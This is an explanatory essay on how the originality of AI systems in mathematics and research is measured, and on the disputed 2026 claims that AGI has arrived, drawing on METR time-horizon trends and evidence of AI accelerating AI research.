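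The 2026 results differ on this test. Dunn's description of the quasi-Riemann proof supports the objection, as do the elliptic curves and the history of the 3SUM result, where people had already devised the approach. Claude's August result on the zeros counts against the objection if Maynard is right that it contains a new idea, though he said only that it seemed to. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis also counts against the objection, because other people have already extended the method. But Alpöge supplied the setting, and Claude's contribution was to see how far to push a known kind of construction.

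The objection in this form is probably false, but the case against it depends on two results and the judgment of a few mathematicians. More mathematicians will be able to judge once they have worked through the hard part of the Riemann proof.

### Solving a problem, posing one and inventing a concept

People chose every problem in the table. Even when a model had the main mathematical insight, someone had already decided the question was worth answering, and often many people had spent years making it precise. This is also common in smaller projects. In *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof from an idea supplied by the human author, who then improved the proof.

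Claude's August result is a partial exception. TechSpot reports that Claude was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis when it arrived at a different theorem. But the theorem addressed a question mathematicians had already posed, since they had been raising the known share of zeros on the critical line for decades.

Computer programs can generate questions that interest mathematicians. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks by comparing numerical properties of many examples, and Erdős was among those who worked on them. But Graffiti could only relate properties that Fajtlowicz had given it. A current model can generate a thousand questions in any field within minutes, but the proof checker Lean can't be used to identify which of them are worth a year of research.

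Inventing a concept goes further, because a concept can change which questions people ask. Around 1830 Évariste Galois used groups, which describe the symmetries of an equation's solutions, to determine which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with roots. Groups later became central to most of mathematics and much of physics. None of the 2026 results has yet produced a concept of that kind. But Galois's main paper appeared only in 1846, 14 years after his death, and mathematicians took decades more to see how much they could do with groups. A comparable concept in a proof from October or November 2026 could easily have gone unnoticed.

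## Measuring originality where nothing can be proved

A proof checker can confirm a theorem, but not whether a new concept like Galois's groups is worth having. Most ideas are even harder to check, and no program can determine whether a research proposal, a product or a theory of history is both new and good. Researchers therefore judge a model's originality by indirect evidence, such as experts' opinions, the results of trying an idea out, and whether other people later had the same idea.

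### Expert opinion before and after the experiment

For the best-known test of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine each wrote a research proposal. Seventy-nine, including some of the writers, reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All the proposals were for better ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as reducing bias and improving factual accuracy.

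The AI proposals came from a form of generate-and-test. For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Software removed the near-duplicates, leaving about 200. Claude expanded these into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote the human and AI proposals in a single style, and in a small check experts could not tell them apart.

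The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The AI proposals averaged 5.62 for novelty and the human ones 4.86, a gap of about 0.57 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI proposal would get a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen human one about 66% of the time. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.30 against 6.53), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

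The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both placed the same proposals among the best and the worst. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished conference papers agree 66–72% of the time.

The human proposals weren't the writers' best work either. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study also compares AI proposals selected from thousands of ideas with a single proposal from each researcher, who had ten days. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in selection in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*

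A proposal that sounds novel may still fail when someone tries it. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The organisers assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 reviews of the projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

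| Average score (out of 10) | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on all four measures, while the human ideas' scores fell substantially only on the overall measure. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas also ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. Counting every review separately makes the overall lead significant, at about 0.39 standard deviations, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the comparison by project is safer.

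The AI ideas looked more novel as proposals but did no better when carried out. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Reviewers of proposals have to guess whether a method would work, and one said that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the methods had led to any improvement. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Claude's ranking may have contributed to the gap between the two results, since it could select proposals only by how well they read.

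Changes to the plans explain little of it. Six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced this human evaluation with an automatic one to save money. Si and colleagues removed those six ideas and found the same pattern.

Carrying out ideas is the more informative test, but it takes a great deal of labor. This test took about 4,400 hours of skilled work and still didn't show whether the human or the AI ideas turned out better. It also covered only a model from 2024 and one narrow kind of research.

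### Looking for the original

A reviewer who finds a proposal novel may not know the paper it resembles. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research contained plagiarism and to search for the source. The experts checked 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the software that Si and colleagues had used, 4 examples those researchers had published, and 10 papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects.

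An expert gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if it took a large part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed those papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including the cases where the authors were unreachable brings the figure to 36%. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. The software uses Claude to check each proposal for copying by comparing it with similar papers, but this check discards only about 1% of proposals.

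All 50 documents came from AI systems, so the test can't show whether human proposals would do better if read with equal suspicion. A match doesn't prove that the model copied, since it may have arrived at the same method independently. A score of 4 is weaker evidence against originality than a 5, because combining existing methods can produce something new, as several of the 2026 proofs did. Even so, seven of the documents had a step-by-step match, which means their ideas weren't historically new.

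### Asking whether later research took up the idea

In a time-split test, the tester picks a date, has a system generate ideas from earlier literature, and checks whether researchers published similar ideas afterwards.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, set the date at June 2023. The model Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI, half of them after searching the earlier literature and half from the name of the topic alone. Software compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and kept the papers that were similar enough. Each of those papers has an impact score

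$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v$$

where *c* is its number of citations, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest *h* among its matches, or zero if it has none.

Searching the literature raised the share of ideas that matched at least one later paper from 42% to 81%, and made the average score 2.5 times as high. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the overall quality of the two groups almost the same (7.44 with a search against 7.40 without, out of 10). Among the ideas that came from a search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on *HindSight*, with a correlation of −0.29. The judge's overall scores could also be misleading. It gave 8 out of 10 to one idea written without a search, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of many agents, but the idea was too broad to match any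 paper.

The test may have leaked, because Llama 3.3's training data ran to December 2023 and could have included papers from the six months after the split. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but a real margin would require the training data to end before the split. Jiang acknowledges that the scoring also rewards conformity. An idea unlike anything published gets zero whether it is brilliant or useless, so the scoring rule itself could produce some of the negative correlation with novelty.

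In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of leakage by training two small models from scratch on papers published before 2025. They first broke the papers into 191 recurring building blocks, such as a training method or a way of evaluating results. One model learned which blocks fit together in a paper, and the other learned which combinations existing researchers were likely to think of. Together, the models ranked all 1,143,135 possible sets of three blocks.

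When the ranking used only how well the blocks fit together, 762 of the top 10,000 sets appeared in papers from 2025, compared with about 21 expected by chance. But 733 of those sets had already appeared together in an earlier paper, and only 29 were completely new, against about 12 by chance. Combinations that a field has already used are evidently much easier to predict than new ones. When Artiles and colleagues also gave some weight to combinations that existing researchers were unlikely to think of, the number of completely new sets rose to 40, but the total fell to 453.

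### AI judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so many studies use language models to rate ideas. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a proposed experiment couldn't answer its research question, for instance because it lacks a fair comparison. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and removed the results. Reviewers had rated the methods as sound in 641 of the papers and unsound in the other 458.

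On average, the 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals under this instruction.

The original reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so they had more information than the models. Twelve experts therefore judged 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these experts judged unsound.

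The earlier arithmetic for verifiers shows that such a judge helps little. If one proposal in ten is sound, only about 12% of the proposals that an average model approves will be sound. The strict instructions raise this to about 17%, but the model then rejects nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. The models date from spring 2026 or before, and later ones may do better.

Language models err differently when they judge novelty, mostly choosing the middle of the scale rather than scoring too generously. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found this using RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas, each with related papers and a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on experts' reviews. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five of the six models tested failed to identify any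 idea at either end of the scale.

The results suggest that the models' novelty ratings are almost useless. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to all five levels of novelty, while choosing levels at random would score about 18. The models' ratings were off by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, and answering "3" every time would give an average error of 0.86.

The models' reasoning was much better than their ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned about 80% of the overlaps with earlier work that the experts had noted, and about 69% of the new features. Schopf and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict the novelty score from the internal state of a smaller, open model at the end of its reasoning. The best result was 25.2, still low but clearly better than asking a much larger model for a score. So some of the information needed for a good rating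 is present in the model, but its answer doesn't reflect it.

Even an accurate novelty rating is a poor guide to whether an idea will work. Zhang and colleagues cite MLRC-Bench, a benchmark of research competitions, in which novelty ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods performed. The ratings may still have been accurate, since a new method can fail, but a developer who trains a system to score well on novelty shouldn't expect its ideas to become more effective.

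### Whether originality costs feasibility

Proposals that sound bold are often hard to carry out. In November 2026, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, compared five ways of generating ideas, using two language models and 40 scientific topics. Their own system, CAR, builds a map of concepts from the literature and has the model apply set operations to it, such as drawing an analogy or linking two unconnected concepts. Three AI judges rated the ideas out of 10:

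| Method | GPT-5.4: originality | GPT-5.4: feasibility | GLM-5.2: originality | GLM-5.2: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' system | 7.16 | 4.37 | 6.45 | 3.40 |
| CAR | 6.75 | 4.97 | 6.89 | 4.59 |
| A single prompt | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.60 | 3.76 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.29 | 5.39 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 7.90 | 5.66 | 6.29 |

No method came first on both originality and feasibility. The AI Scientist's ideas were the most feasible with either model, but with GPT-5.4 they were also by far the least original. However, CAR beat a single prompt on both measures with both models, so a better method can improve originality and feasibility together, even if the best methods still have to give up some of one for the other.

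The trade-off between novelty and feasibility is also clearer in AI judges' ratings than in people's. The judges' originality scores agreed only modestly with experts' (a rank correlation of 0.36–0.38). In the human reviews that Si and colleagues collected in 2024, novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) found a weak positive correlation (0.23), but from only six experts.

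Low feasibility ratings may also be too pessimistic. Yu and colleagues had the same software carry out ideas from CAR and The AI Scientist-v2 on eight machine-learning tasks. CAR won 75% of its comparisons with other systems and The AI Scientist-v2 won 56%, although the judges had considered CAR's ideas less feasible. The judges had rated a different set of ideas, so the comparison is only suggestive.

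An idea can also sound original because it has little content. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls GPT-5.5's proposals "novel-but-empty" because AI judges rated them high on novelty and much lower on quality.

### Unusual answers, and the same unusual answers

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different answers instead of a single correct one. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a program calculates how far apart the words are in meaning.

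Language models do well on both tasks. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked three chatbots and 256 people to list uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, but the best human answers were as good or better. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues later compared several models with 100,000 people on the word task. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people outscored every model on average.

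These tests are quick and allow direct comparison with many people. But they set a low bar for ideas. Someone who picked rare nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well on the word task. Some of the tests are also decades old, so a model's training text probably contains long lists of uses for a brick. A high score shows that a model can produce varied associations, which may help in finding a new idea but is much less than having one.

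Scoring answers one at a time also hides how much they resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. A reader who saw only one answer might find it quite good.

Artiles and colleagues measured this sameness in research ideas. Each idea combined three building blocks from a list of 273, and each method produced 300 ideas. To count how many of the ideas were effectively different, they used the Vendi score:

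$$\text{effective number of ideas} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The λ values come from a table of how similar each idea is to every other, and they add up to 1. If four ideas form two pairs, where the ideas within each pair are identical but the two pairs have nothing in common, the values are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

When Claude Opus 4.7 produced its 300 ideas in separate conversations, they amounted to only 56.5 different ones. When it wrote all 300 in one conversation and could see its earlier answers, they amounted to 197.9. The repetition therefore comes partly from how people use models, and a better procedure can remove much of it. The researchers' own method, which favours combinations that existing researchers are unlikely to think of, reached 225.2, and random selection reached 250.4.

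Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas from each method. Claude's separately generated ideas and those from the researchers' method had the same average rating for overall quality, although one set was four times as varied as the other. The sample is small, and two of the researchers founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas. But the equal ratings illustrate why scoring each idea on its own can't reveal a lack of variety.

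Different companies' models also make some of the same choices. Claude and Gemini chose their combinations separately, yet about 5% of the combinations chosen by either model were chosen by both. There are 3.35 million possible combinations, so two random sets of 300 would almost never share even one. Refining and testing Claude's ideas with an automated research system made them more alike. The number about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rose from two of the ten rated ideas to eight.

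The similarity of models' ideas does little harm when one laboratory asks for one idea, but if a thousand laboratories ask the same few models, many may end up working on the same project. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the range of ideas that models generate with the range in published papers, instead of rating ideas individually.

### The Einstein test

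Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a much more ambitious time-split test. Developers would train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A model that succeeded couldn't have found the theory in its training data. The test also wouldn't need a panel to judge whether the idea seemed promising, because physicists have tested general relativity for a century.

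The model's theory would have to give the right numbers. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and *e* measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this gives about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

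This number alone wouldn't be enough. Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a formula in 1898 that gives the same result, but he derived it from a theory that physicists rejected. A model with a 1911 cutoff might have been trained on it. The bending of starlight as it passes the Sun is a better check. Einstein predicted 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, while his finished theory gives about 1.75, so a model couldn't get the right answer by repeating his 1911 figure.

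Success would show that a machine can take one of the largest conceptual steps in the history of physics, but the size of the step depends heavily on the starting date. By 1911 Einstein had already published his central insight, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had developed the tools for describing curved spaces. A model given all of this would be finishing a project others had begun. Starting in 1904, before special relativity, would be much harder. One success could also be luck, so a convincing test would need several starting dates and several discoveries.

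Leakage is a serious practical problem. A scan of a book from 1900 may include an introduction from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge, because the example answers come from people who know how physics turned out or from models trained on modern text. Even the prompt can introduce it. A tester who asks whether gravity could be a curvature of space and time has supplied the main idea. A modern physicist who picks out the promising theory from 10,000 that the model produced does the same, though less obviously.

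There is also far less text to train on. Researchers including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth have built Ranke-4B, a family of small models trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, which for the earliest model ends in 1913. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 190 times as many. A model with a 1911 cutoff might therefore fail because it was bad at mathematics in general, and we would learn nothing about its originality. Developers could train it further on mathematics problems with a verifier, but they would have to exclude any mathematics that came later.

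Ranke-4B is a step towards such a test, but its builders meant it for research in history and the social sciences. With 4 billion weights, it is also much too small to be a fair candidate. The frozen models that Artiles and colleagues trained on papers from before 2025 have already completed a modest version of the test, over one year instead of four. But they could only choose among building blocks from earlier papers. General relativity required physicists to give up the idea that gravity is a force acting in flat space, and no selection from a fixed list could express that change.

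### Finding the question

Even in the Einstein test, the tester chooses the subject, gravity. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that this leaves out the most important part of research. Wolf had been an excellent student and was disappointed to find himself a mediocre researcher. He concluded that school rewards answers that others already know, while great scientists ask questions that nobody has thought of or dared to ask. Copernicus, for example, had to doubt the account of the Earth in nearly every book available to him.

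Wolf thinks current training makes models into excellent students. It rewards them for matching known answers, so it does little to encourage them to question what their training text takes for granted. This is a plausible criticism of current training, but not evidence of a permanent limit, because developers could reward something else. They would need a way to recognize good questions, which is difficult because most questions that challenge accepted beliefs are bad, and it can take decades to find out which are not. Wolf's distinction between answering questions and asking new ones is also less sharp in practice, since researchers often discover the important question while trying to answer another.

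The most recent evidence about open-ended research is a trial that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

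On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits reinforce one another, because criticism and further attempts can turn an ordinary first idea into a good one, but a model that overrates its first attempt is unlikely to make another. The trial covers one organisation's tasks and standards, so it can't show how the models would do in a chemistry laboratory. It does show that the weakness persists in the same generation of models that can prove difficult theorems when a proof checker rejects their bad first attempts.

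The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test invention more directly with ARC-AGI-4, which it expects to release in early 2027. The benchmark targets what the foundation calls the invention gap, the distance between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers of each game wrote its rules, so players always had something definite to discover. A test of invention has to give credit for solutions its designers never thought of.

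Testers could score only the result, as AlphaEvolve's evaluators do, and let a system reach it by any method. They could then measure invention without agreeing on what counts as original. But such scoring fixes the goal in advance, so it could reward a new answer without measuring the ability to find a question worth asking, which Wolf considers most important.

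## Why claims of imminent general intelligence are disputed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes his guess that people will one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived".

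The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has a benchmark of such work called GDPval. But EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI instead highlighted Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation that runs that benchmark said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

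The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned what "smarter than humans" could mean unless someone specifies which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. Her objection is harder to answer than Walsh's because a better model wouldn't resolve it. But it also applies to people who flatly deny that Astra is AGI without saying what would count.

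### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

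The Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. Other tests on its list need a body or a lot of time. The coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, but OpenAI's evaluations of Astra covered software and office work, not robots. The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, but Astra had been out for one week when the Society published its comparison.

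The Society also distinguishes Astra's record from that of its developer, OpenAI. In the same weeks as the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

The list includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. An AI would have to:

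- follow the plot of a new film
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms
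- make a Nobel-quality scientific discovery, on the same terms
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. In a September passage reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of the tasks as far as he knew, and that he would like to see Astra try. Some results come close. Astra learned 55 unfamiliar games, but they were small grid puzzles, not commercial video games. Models have translated many new proofs into Lean, but the task requires them to handle arbitrary proofs.

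Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, since someone who could do everything on the list except win a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel would score seven and fail, as would almost everyone who has ever lived. Passing would be impressive evidence of human breadth, but failing would be only weak evidence against it.

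### The argument that AGI is near

People who think AGI is imminent rarely rest their case on one model. They argue from a trend, and the argument has four premises:

1. The measured abilities of AI are rising fast.
2. They will go on rising.
3. The measurements track general ability.
4. No essential ability is missing.

If all four premises are true, a system with human breadth should arrive soon. Most people in this dispute accept the first and disagree about one of the others.

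### How fast measured ability is rising

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It has skilled people carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. A simple way to write such a curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

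where *t* is the time a task takes a person and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this *h* the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If *b* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can keep working. A model with a 27-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and it may finish them in minutes.

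GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 6.5 months over the whole series and about every 4.3 months since 2023. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

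A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away from 27. At 3.6 months each, models would reach it in about nine months, or around September 2027. If doubling takes seven months, they would need about 18. Asking for more reliability or longer tasks moves the date much further:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
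| One working month, 80% success | 4.6 | 17 months | 32 months |
| One working year, 80% success | 8.2 | 30 months | 57 months |

The last two rows assume that *b* is 1 and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

The human times behind these figures are uncertain because few people attempt the longest tasks, and METR has to estimate the time for some tasks that nobody finished. In March, METR (2026) thought that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%. An error of that size would shift the September 2027 date by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if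 the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take about two minutes, so models crossed that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in time horizons through 2024 and early 2025 therefore looked faster than the underlying improvement. Horizons have since passed 30 minutes, so this can't explain their recent rapid growth.

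The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows a rise, with the best score climbing by about 14 points a year from September 2024. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 in September 2026, up from 163, and that Marcus thought this showed progress but no departure from the trend. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, a gain of five points in about two months, when the earlier trend would have given between two and three. The first premise is therefore well supported, though one jump is not enough to establish a faster trend.

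### Whether the rise will continue

The fact that a trend has held so far is not enough reason to expect it to continue. People who expect this one to continue or steepen point to AI systems that help build the next ones.

Their main evidence is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index, and that since October 2025 the rate has been about 29, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI, but stressed that this was a guess. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

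Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same.) Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

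In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* in Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or the term had a different meaning in each.

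A laboratory could automate most of its coding and still see little overall gain, because coding is only part of a research project. If coding takes up 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. To go much further, AI would have to take over those parts too.

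OpenAI's account suggests this has only begun. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

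Hardware could also slow the trend. Voss cites the researcher Tim Dettmers, who predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027 because each generation of chips brings a smaller gain in performance per unit of power. One generation delivered three times the performance for 1.7 times the power, a 76% gain in efficiency. The next delivered 2.5 times the performance for another 1.7 times the power, a 47% gain. Dettmers may still be right about chips, but measured progress has sped up so far.

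The second premise is plausible for the next year, because AI is clearly doing more of the work and METR found nothing that would soon stop this. It is much less certain over the four or five years in the slowest extrapolation above.

### Whether the measurements track general ability

METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning improves performance most easily on such tasks, so progress on them could be much faster than progress on other tasks.

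*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how METR tested this by adding tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A single round of testing can't show whether models' judgement lags their coding by a year or two or will keep falling further behind.

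Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with what agents do inside companies. Some forecasters convert scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. At 80% success, their horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. In another of Naam's comparisons, the horizon is 26.7 hours, while the real ones are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

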